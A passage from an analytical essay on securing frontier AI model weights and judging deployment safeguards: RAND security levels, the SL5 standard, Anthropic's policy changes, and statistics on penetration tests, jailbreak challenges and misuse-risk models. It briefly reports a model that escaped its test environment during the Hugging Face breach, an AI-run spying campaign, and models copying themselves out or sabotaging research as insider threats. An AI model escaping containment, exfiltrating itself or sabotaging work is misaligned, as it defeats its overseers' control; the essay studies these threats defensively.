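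Much of the list has this problem. For example, a company could count an annual training video as an insider-threat program. Extra effort in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another, because an attacker can choose the weakest route. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model weights to someone who walks in and takes a disk.

It is also unknown how closely the lists match the outcomes. Nevo and colleagues worked from interviews, workshops and published sources, and did not build benchmark systems and attack them. Past thefts provide little to compare against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though at least one leading model had leaked before RAND's report. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security, because victims are least likely to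 notice the best attackers.

Nevo and colleagues therefore call the benchmarks preliminary and expect to correct them as the field changes. They write that the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they want security teams to use them to inform their own judgment, not replace it. A company that lacks much of the SL3 list, for example, probably isn't at SL3, but having everything on the list doesn't guarantee that it is.

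### Standards built on the scale

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn the top level, SL5, into a detailed standard. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

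The web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains. The controls add requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a catalog from the US government's standards agency that many high-security organizations already use. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorize certain actions but lets each organization decide which ones. The SL5 version directs companies to focus on actions involving protected models and their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

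Under the standard, companies keep their most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", sealed-off sections of a network that has no outside connections. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. A physical limit on bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if other defenses fail. At one megabit per second, for example, transferring a one-terabyte file out would take about three months. Because of this limit, companies that train a model across several sites may have to carry data between them on encrypted disks or give up such training.

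Thiergart and colleagues use "SL5" more broadly than RAND does. Their draft also protects research software and the data going into and out of models, and it covers sabotage as well as theft. But this first version is narrower in that it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialized chips and vetted staff. SL5 requires many ordinary controls that the draft leaves for later versions, so a company could implement all 43 controls in the draft and still not meet the full standard.

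In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues also extended the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. They kept the five attacker classes, consulted 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. These six include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing information out of employees in conversation.

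These attacks matter more for insights because an insight can be small. A bandwidth limit that keeps a terabyte of weights from being copied out doesn't stop a researcher from explaining a training method in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore base their five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, mainly on dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. At ISL3, the company sets up formal compartments with lists of authorized people, and at ISL4 it separates them cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the benchmark also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

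A company can aim for different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that pursues level 4 for weights but stays at level 2 for insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. A company that claims to be "at level 4" therefore has to specify what it is protecting and whether it means an outcome or a checklist.

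### Whether any system can stop a leading state

The experts who told RAND that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation have a strong case. A model normally has to be unencrypted somewhere inside a chip while it is in use. Engineers have to maintain the machines, and the company has to buy equipment from outside suppliers. A state with a thousand specialists and several years can look for weaknesses in all of these at once. Nevo and colleagues point out that attackers have breached US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program, which presumably took security more seriously than most software companies do. They also write that ordinary products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

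Even SL5, RAND's highest level, requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations, not all of them. A system that stops nine in ten such operations is still well worth having. It also forces a state to use its best people and methods, which the state then can't use elsewhere.

This reply works, but it weakens the scale. Like "highly protected" in Anthropic's 2025 policy, "most" has no number attached. The risk of theft also grows with repeated attempts. Suppose ten OC4 operations target the same company in a year, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). The company would meet the definition of SL4, because it stops most standard state operations, but it would still probably lose its weights within the year.

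The objection is strongest for a model that serves customers over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a partial answer, a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models. The design uses devices that let data flow in only one direction, with limited connectivity and fixed software as the tradeoffs. Thiergart and colleagues address an easier problem, because they mainly consider companies that use their best models internally to automate AI research. Such a company can cut its network off from the outside world. Even so, they leave open whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

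The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts current best practice below SL5 and says that, on the default path, AI will likely be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to speed up work toward SL5.

### AI and the attacker classes

RAND measured attackers by how many people, months and dollars they could put into an attack. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, change how much the same number of people can do with the same budget.

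Until recently, there was little evidence that this mattered much for unskilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, which focused on attackers below expert level, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Participants generally struggled even with AI's help. The improvement from using AI was not statistically significant, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

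In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human hackers and found that by April 2026, AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people with no special expertise. AI has also attacked real targets. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a spying campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself, which Anthropic reported in late 2025. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a model found new software flaws and escaped from its test environment before breaking into the company's systems.

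RAND's definitions still apply when attackers use AI agents. OC3 covers operations comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months, so a novice whose AI agents can match such a team already counts as OC3. But AI agents change how many attackers belong to each class. A company that settled for SL2 because it thought few syndicates would target it now has to consider that individuals may be able to attack it with a syndicate's skill.

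The 2024 scores have become outdated faster than the definitions. Nevo and colleagues marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five attacks specific to AI. They did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, though AI models can now find such flaws. Amateurs scored 1 for that attack in 2024. If AI has raised their chance of success above 20 percent, defenses against it belong at SL1 under RAND's rule. A company could then keep every measure on its old SL1 list and still fail to stop amateurs.

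AI probably helps less with attacks that need a physical presence or the power of a government, such as getting a spy hired or tapping a telephone network. If so, it has narrowed the gap between amateurs and syndicates more than the gap between syndicates and states. This is hard to show on a single scale where each class can do everything the classes below it can, because an amateur with good AI agents might find software flaws as well as a syndicate does but not know how to bribe an engineer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which concerns models whose weights are public, draws on RAND's classes and other sources but describes attackers by six separate attributes.

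RAND has not yet revised the classes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged in July 2026, and their main expert workshop, held in May 2025, predates the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested by almost a year. The attacker may also be the company's own model. Thiergart and colleagues classify this as a kind of insider threat, in which a model tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Many of their defenses against states would also work against such a model, but their first draft includes none designed specifically for it.

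## Which security level a model needs, and whether a company meets it

RAND's scale measures how well a company protects its model weights, not how much protection a particular model needs. Companies and regulators decide that in their frameworks, usually by requiring stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities.

| Framework | Model's abilities | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Significant help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks | RAND SL2 |
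| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially speeds up AI progress | RAND SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automates the work of AI research teams | RAND SL4 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help for novices with known weapons | ASL-3, against most non-state attackers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least ASL-4, against states |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (recommendations) | Significant help for novices with known weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
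| Anthropic, July 2026 (recommendations) | Novel weapons, or automated research in key fields | "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | A list of controls, with no RAND level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | Left for a later update |
| EU code, March 2025 draft | Any model under the code's security rules | At least RAND SL3 or an equivalent |
| EU code, final version | Any model under the code's security rules | A goal that the company sets |

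Google DeepMind and Anthropic agree that a model able to automate AI research needs better protection than one that helps novices with known weapons. There is less agreement on how much protection the weapons model needs. Google DeepMind recommends SL2, which should stop professional attackers who look for easy targets. The EU's draft code would have required SL3 for every model it covered, but the final code specifies no level. Some companies promise to protect their weights without saying which capabilities would lead them to strengthen that protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 11 policies that include weight security and only nine that include capability thresholds.

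Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards despite their similar names. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, including senior researchers who already work with the weights. ASL-3 should also stop the syndicates, but since May 2025 it has not covered those researchers.

### From capability to attacker

To choose a security level, a company has to work out who would want a model's weights, what they would gain, and whether they have an easier way to get the same help.

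For known chemical and biological weapons, novices would gain the most. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails and usually has at least one bottleneck. A model would therefore help mainly through repeated conversations over a long period. Stolen weights would be ideal for this, since the thief could run the model unmonitored for months. But novices would struggle to steal the weights, and the states capable of doing so would gain little from them. Anthropic left such states out of its security standard because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

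Getting around the safeguards can also be much easier than stealing a model's weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the key let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but gave them no access to the weights. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

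Model theft is a greater concern for novel weapons because the likely attackers are well-funded teams of specialists. Such a team could hire hackers to steal a model, and the expense would be worthwhile if the model supplied expertise the team lacked.

A model that can automate AI research would appeal most to rival developers and to states with large data centers. They would want to run thousands of copies without limits, so stealing the model would serve them better than jailbreaking an account, which the developer can cap or close. Google DeepMind argues for SL4 because a thief with enough computing power could quickly use such a model to build much more powerful ones. Anthropic also recommends SL4, with the condition that a developer needs to withstand the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Countries or companies inside such a regime would not have to treat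 each other as threats to their weights.

This reasoning fits cyberattacks less well. The argument for modest security around weapons knowledge is that the people who want it would be bad at stealing it, but those who want a hacking model are often hackers themselves. Google DeepMind's SL2 recommendation for cyber abilities therefore looks low, at least for models that could substantially help professional criminals.

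The easier route can also change as safeguards improve. Suppose a team can buy a new jailbreak for $50,000 and each one works for two weeks before the developer patches it. A year of access would take 26 jailbreaks and cost $1.3 million, more than the $1 million RAND budgets for a criminal syndicate's whole operation. A team that already had the hardware to run the model might then prefer to steal the weights. If each jailbreak lasted six months, the team would pay only $100,000 a year and have little reason to steal. Anthropic made a similar point in its August 2026 Risk Report, writing that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as it tightens customer checks and makes its models harder to copy through their answers. A company that improves only its deployment safeguards may therefore need better weight security for the same model.

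### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and anyone a state had compromised, from the ASL-3 security standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days after the change, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. They have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Basic insiders, whom the standard still covers, have no such access and cannot request it. The standard therefore excludes the employees who could most easily steal the weights.

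Anthropic's main reason was the one about novices, that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model. Another was that few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so the company did not think they affected the level of risk much. The third was that ASL-3 security also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and with those the company was mostly worried about the model sabotaging its work from inside, which requires no theft.

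These reasons support giving insiders a low priority better than they support leaving them out. Theft may still be likely even though jailbreaks are more likely. The damage also depends little on how many employees could steal the file, since any one of them could post it online.

The exclusion also makes the scope of the rest of the standard less clear. Organized criminals remain in scope, and Anthropic's list of attack methods includes coercing employees into helping. RAND's experts estimated that a crime syndicate using bribery against an average technology company would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. But a researcher with access to the weights who takes a bribe is a sophisticated insider, so it's unclear from Anthropic's policy whether the company has to stop a criminal gang that uses one.

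The timing of the change is harder to defend than the reasoning behind it. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not meet the standard, it had to pause training of comparable or more capable models and find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, as a last resort, delete the weights. Anthropic narrowed the standard just before these requirements could apply, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the earlier version. In its favor, Anthropic recorded the change publicly and had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

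The change in the footnote did not remove any protection. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights still needs a second person's approval, which makes theft harder for a lone insider. But Anthropic no longer had to show that such measures were good enough to protect against lone insiders.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has since called on frontier developers to protect their weights and training systems against threats from inside the company as well as outside. Anthropic's recommendation for automated research includes protection even against the chief executive, which thezvi welcomed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. ASL-3 itself still excludes some insider threats.

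### The novel-weapons threshold of May 2026

A company can also change what its standard demands by redefining which models it covers. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, one of the two thresholds at which it recommends security around SL4.

In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had described the danger as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support, making and using novel weapons that would do far more damage than COVID-19. The company assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, by asking whether the model could give "uplift", or additional help, to groups that were already well resourced. It judged that the model could not yet do so.

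Under the new wording, a model has to "functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise. A well-resourced team that would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists must be able to use the model instead, for the whole process from designing the agent to deploying it. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic broadened the threshold to include weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, not just far worse ones. But a model must now be able to replace a leading specialist, which is a much higher bar than giving a team some help. Suppose a team has been stuck for two years on keeping an agent stable in the air, and a model can solve that problem but can't help design the agent. The model gives the team a great deal of uplift, but it does not meet the new threshold because the team still needs a specialist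 for the design.

The company's stated reason is that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". There is a sensible case for this, since almost any good model gives a biologist some help, and a threshold based on help alone does little to identify when the danger becomes serious. If a shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to such weapons, it makes sense to ask whether a model can replace a specialist.

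But a specialist's knowledge may matter most at a single step. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi argues that an attacker may face only one or a few bottlenecks, and that even one conversation with a model might clear them. That argument is about how much a single exchange can help, but it applies equally to a threshold that requires help with the whole process. thezvi also accuses Anthropic of having "moved some goalposts" in interpreting biology results for its Mythos 5 model, but acknowledges that the company imposed very strict classifiers.

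After the change, the novel-weapons threshold no longer requires the company to compare its weight security with SL4 for a model that would have crossed the old threshold but falls short of the new one. The automated-research threshold can still require that comparison.

### Staff of the cloud providers

AI companies rent much of their computing power, so their models' weights are often on machines that another company runs. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this violates Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

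The argument has three steps. First, a developer's model weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. Second, ASL-3 requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post's author takes this to include teams at the companies that host the weights. Third, Anthropic seems unlikely to withstand such a team. This last step is plausible because a large provider's staff control the buildings, the hardware and much of the software. The author concedes that the commitment is a little ambiguous, and sent Anthropic a similar version of the argument a month or two before publishing the post.

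Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied with a note. The author then pointed readers to it as probably valuable context, but was unsure what to make of it.

Anthropic's published documents contain several possible defenses. One is that the standard excludes a provider's engineers with access to the relevant machines because they are sophisticated insiders. This is hard to sustain because Anthropic put its definitions of insiders in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd way to describe another company's staff.

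A better defense is that ASL-3 has a less noticed exclusion for about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. The largest cloud companies could well be among them. However, Anthropic does not name the groups, and a reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on the list of covered attackers is unlikely to guess that the best-placed teams might be excluded.

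The company can also point to its requirements for partners. According to Anthropic, third parties that host its models must have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders, separation of systems, and records and approval of access. These controls should help against a rogue engineer at a provider, but much less if the provider's management orders the theft, because the provider operates the controls.

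A cloud company has strong reasons not to steal from a customer, since discovery could ruin its business. That makes an attack less likely, but it does not make Anthropic "highly protected" against one. The post identifies a real weakness, though the exclusion of the ten groups makes it unclear whether Anthropic has broken its policy. The answer matters less for the weapons risk behind ASL-3, because a cloud company has no obvious motive to give an unguarded model to would-be terrorists. It matters more for models that automate AI research, which a provider with its own AI business might want for itself.

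### The August 2026 security appendix

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, ran to more than 100 pages and covered weight security in an appendix of about two pages. The second, published on August 14 and covering the period to July 15, has a similar appendix. ai.rud.is reports that the second report describes ASL-3 as protection against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. ASL-3 still doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such states.

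The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on how fast data can leave secure systems
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of programs allowed to run on company devices
- hardware security keys
- authorization of individual devices
- restrictions on where cloud data can be stored
- hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts
- separation of the network into segments
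- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved network locations

Anthropic attached caveats to six of these controls but redacted the caveats and did not indicate which six they apply to. Readers therefore know that most of the controls are qualified, but not whether a given caveat is a minor technicality or exempts a large group of machines. The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of exemptions would be very useful to an attacker, but readers of the public version cannot confidently judge how well the controls work.

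Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It says that the incentive to steal is growing, that AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenses are maturing, and that the company is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity. This lends some support to the first step of the LessWrong post's argument.

The admission about states matters most at the threshold for automated research, where Anthropic recommends security around SL4. According to thezvi, the company judged in August that its models could not yet replace its research staff and had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress, so this threshold did not yet trigger the recommendation. In the November filing that Zinner quotes, the company placed itself over the threshold, partly because of the progress it expected. The August appendix cannot show whether Anthropic's security is adequate above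 that threshold, because it measures the controls against ASL-3, which does not cover the targeted state operations that SL4 is meant to stop.

### Evidence that a company meets its level

A list of controls is the easiest evidence to publish. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had added more than 100 controls for ASL-3, and that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5 percent minimum it had expected to need. These figures are evidence of effort, but they do not measure how much harder theft has become, and a control on the list can be weak. Anthropic called its bandwidth limits "preliminary" and expected that "over time" they would become tight enough to make copying the weights out unnoticed very difficult. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" as future work, so it knew that some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

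Anthropic holds several security certificates from outside auditors, including ISO 27001, for which auditors examine how an organization manages information security, and SOC 2 Type 2, for which they check whether selected controls worked over a period of months. Thousands of ordinary companies have the same certificates. They are good evidence that staff follow procedures, and a company without them would deserve suspicion. But the auditors do not test security by trying to steal the model's weights, and neither certificate specifies which attackers a company should be able to stop. The outside audits of Anthropic's initial ASL-3 design are more relevant. They led to what the company called important suggestions for improvement, which it did not publish.

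The absence of any known theft is good evidence of security only if the company would probably have noticed a theft. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone stole a company's weights last year, and the company reports no sign of it. If the company would detect half of all thefts, the outsider should lower the estimate to about 5 percent (0.05 / 0.95). If it would detect only one in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent (0.09 / 0.99). Decoy files and good access records help to catch thieves, and they also make a year with no detected theft stronger evidence that none occurred.

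Penetration tests, in which hired experts attack the company's systems, come closest to testing the outcome itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for regular, broad tests by independent experts with a record of success in competitions. But even if twenty independent attacks all fail, the company can rule out only success rates above roughly 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If each attack had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of twenty failures would be (1 − p)^20, which drops to about 5 percent when p is 14 percent.

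| Independent attacks, all failed | Success rate not ruled out at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 78 percent |
| 5 | Up to 45 percent |
| 20 | Up to 14 percent |
| 59 | Up to 5 percent |
| 299 | Up to 1 percent |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a company that has to withstand repeated attacks cannot ignore them, because at a success rate of 14 percent, five real attempts would give thieves a slightly better than even chance of getting the weights. Tests that reproduce a serious attacker are also expensive. If each full-scale test cost $1 million, the budget RAND assigns to a syndicate's operation, 59 tests would cost $59 million.

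The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. Two teams that each try ten variations on one idea have run closer to two tests than twenty, and after two failures the limit is 78 percent. The limit also applies only to attackers like those the company hired, and to the company's systems at the time of the tests. Twenty failures by teams with a syndicate's skills are almost no evidence that the company could stop a state that can plant an employee or tamper with a supplier's hardware. If the testers may not bribe anyone, the tests don't measure whether bribery would work.

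Testing each layer of defense separately can help. Suppose a thief has to get through two layers, and twenty attacks on each one fail. The chance of getting through each layer is then at most 14 percent, so the chance of getting through both is at most about 2 percent (0.14 × 0.14), with at least 90 percent confidence overall. This calculation works only if breaking one layer doesn't make the other easier to break, so it fails if a single administrator's account controls both. To test the second layer, the company has to let the testers start from inside the first, for example with an employee's laptop and password. This is also a more realistic test of what happens after an employee has been tricked.

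A company could therefore make its claim much more informative by publishing how many attacks it commissioned, what skills and access the testers had, and how far they got. In its account of ASL-3, Anthropic described the kinds of test it runs but gave none of these details. Its newer reports disclose more about its risks in general, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic proposes that developers publish only an outline of their security and give the details to a government agency on request. The agency could then judge whether the six hidden caveats matter, provided it had staff who knew how to attack such a system.

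## What evidence shows that deployment safeguards work

Companies can test deployment safeguards far more often than weight security. A realistic attempt to steal a model's weights can cost as much as a criminal operation, but anyone with an account can try to get past a classifier, and a company can pay hundreds of people to try. These tests show how much effort an attack takes. Whether the safeguards are adequate also depends on how many real attackers would make that effort and how much harm they would do, which red teams cannot measure.

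### How to measure each layer

| Layer | What the company can measure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Share of dangerous requests it refuses | How long a persistent attacker needs |
| Input and output classifiers | Share of dangerous exchanges they block, and of harmless ones they block by mistake | Attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Access tiers | Number of exempt users and the checks they passed | Whether those users are honest and keep their credentials safe |
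| Offline monitoring | Share of known misuse it flags, and how soon | Misuse that nobody recognizes |
| Bug bounty | Number of active testers, and hours per jailbreak | Jailbreaks that people keep or sell |
| Rapid response | Time from report to fix, and how well similar attacks work afterward | Entirely new kinds of attack |

A refusal rate is hard to interpret because an attacker who can keep trying cares mostly about how long it takes to find a jailbreak that works. OpenAI reported a 91.5 percent refusal rate for Astra against cybersecurity jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who made twenty would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^20). The true chance could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent, and a model that withstands one version of a trick will often withstand the next.

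A classifier's results depend on how many false alarms the company will accept. In a 2026 post about the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of fairly harmless requests that it blocks to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Some of the blocked work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, looks much the same whether a criminal or a security professional does it. Anthropic blocks such requests until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A company could therefore block a larger share of dangerous requests by turning away more honest users, so that share means little without the rate of false alarms.

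Access tiers exempt some of those users from the classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions and that a few hundred other users also had them. It also offers a version without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organizations only to individual employees who need them, rather than to the whole organization. Assessing the safeguards for exempt users requires evidence about vetting and stolen credentials rather than classifiers.

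A bug bounty pays outsiders for jailbreaks they report. Anthropic's first ASL-3 bounty paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. By February 2026 the maximum was $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part. Someone who can get more for a jailbreak on the black market has a reason to sell it there instead of reporting it. Anthropic pays outside firms to look for such sales, and treats evidence that jailbreaks are worth more than its bounty as a sign that the program may not be working.

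### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

A developer whose model cannot help with a weapon does not need this evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability an "inability safety case." It distinguishes this from a case based on control measures, which a developer needs once the model has the ability.

For models of the second kind, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which threat actors they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it writes down why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. These steps structure the argument,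 but the developer still has to connect its test results to the harm it wants to prevent.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way an imaginary developer could show that its safeguards work. The developer sets a limit on expected harm. Experts write a set of requests that a would-be attacker would need answered, and a red team tries to get the answers from the model with its safeguards in place. For each tester, the developer records how many requests have succeeded after a given number of hours. It grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. Testers who would have been banned for their behavior keep their accounts, but the developer increases their recorded hours by the time a real attacker would have lost.

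Suppose 100 people a year would like to use a model to make a weapon. Testers need about 50 hours to get past its safeguards, and experts think 5 percent of the 100 would put in that much work. If 10 percent of those five people succeed, the developer should expect 0.5 successes a year (100 × 0.05 × 0.10). If the safeguards took only 5 hours to beat, perhaps 20 percent would persist, and the estimate would rise to 2 a year (100 × 0.20 × 0.10). A developer with a limit of one success a year would find only the first set of safeguards adequate. That limit would be unacceptably high for a weapon that could kill thousands, and is used here only to keep the arithmetic simple.

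| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | 100 a year | Experts guess |
| Effort needed to beat the safeguards | 50 hours | A red team measures it |
| Share willing to spend that effort | 5 percent | Experts guess |
| Share of those who succeed | 10 percent | Experts guess, with some help from trials |
| Harm from each success | Left out above | Experts guess, using past disasters |

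Only one of the five inputs comes directly from testing the safeguards. If the experts think there could be from 10 to 1,000 attackers, and that the willing share could be from 2 to 20 percent, the estimate ranges from 0.02 to 20 successes a year. More red-teaming would do little to narrow that range. The method is better at comparing safeguards, because the number of attackers is the same for each set being compared. In the example, the weaker safeguards are four times as dangerous whether there are 10 attackers or 1,000.

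Trials can help a developer estimate the success rate, but they test something easier than a real attempt. In one Anthropic trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those who had only the internet. All the participants made critical errors. Nobody had to carry out a plan, so the developer has to guess how much a better plan raises the chance of producing a weapon.

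An estimate that Anthropic made in August 2026 shows how wide the range can be. It concerned novel weapons from well-resourced groups, not known weapons from novices. According to thezvi, the company put the chance that a given threat actor would try at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplied together, these ranges span a factor of 400, as did the overall estimates, which ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. thezvi considers some of the inputs much too low, especially the chance of use.

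### The full model and its trigger

In the example above, people either put in 50 hours or give up. Clymer and colleagues let the time vary continuously:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected harm from each success. The function f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time t they are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after that much time. The developer calculates the risk with the guarded model and subtracts the risk without any model. If 0.5 successes are expected with the guarded model and 0.1 without any model, the model adds 0.4.

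The formula represents safeguards as a delay for the attacker. Suppose someone with an unguarded model asks five useful questions a day and has a 10 percent chance of success after 300 answers, which takes 60 days. If getting 300 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days of work, the same person doesn't reach a 10 percent chance until day 100, and many would have given up by then. In symbols, p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q), where r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker makes per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get them past the safeguards.

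Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk model and acknowledge that some are false. One is that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Another is that attackers ask a guarded model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded one. The developer is supposed to err on the side of caution by choosing values that overstate the risk, but an estimate that is too pessimistic can lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily.

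Testing continues after release. The red team searches for new jailbreaks, including ones that other people post or sell, and the developer updates its risk estimate. If the estimate is heading toward the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary, but they tested it in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. Because attempts to cause harm take a long time, the risk did not pass the limit until three months later. The result depends on inputs they invented, and they concede that a month would be too slow if an attacker could do great harm within days. Many cyberattacks could be that fast.

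### Anthropic's case for ASL-3

Anthropic did not attempt this kind of calculation when it activated ASL-3 because, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it had no solid real-world statistics for estimating the probability of catastrophe. Its standard required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which it interpreted to mean that it must find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might interpret the standard more strictly, for example as covering unlikely paths too.

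Clymer and colleagues would answer that an uncertain model is usually more useful than no model. Anthropic was right that most of the inputs would have been guesses, but without an estimate or a limit, its standard had no pass mark. OpenAI's tests of Astra had the same problem.

Anthropic judged that the most likely path to misuse was for a novice to find a universal jailbreak online and use it to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore focused on making such jailbreaks hard to find and on noticing and fixing them quickly.

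Some of the evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of those four spent at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Before the challenge, 405 invited testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of the classifiers. None found a jailbreak that answered most questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

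A jailbreak has to be found only once, so the failure of 335 people is less reassuring than it looks. If one of the four who succeeded had posted a working method, others could have used it without spending 50 hours on the search, though they might still have needed some skill. Even people who had already answered seven questions took at least three more hours on the eighth, and they had feedback from a grader on how close they were, which a real attacker would lack.

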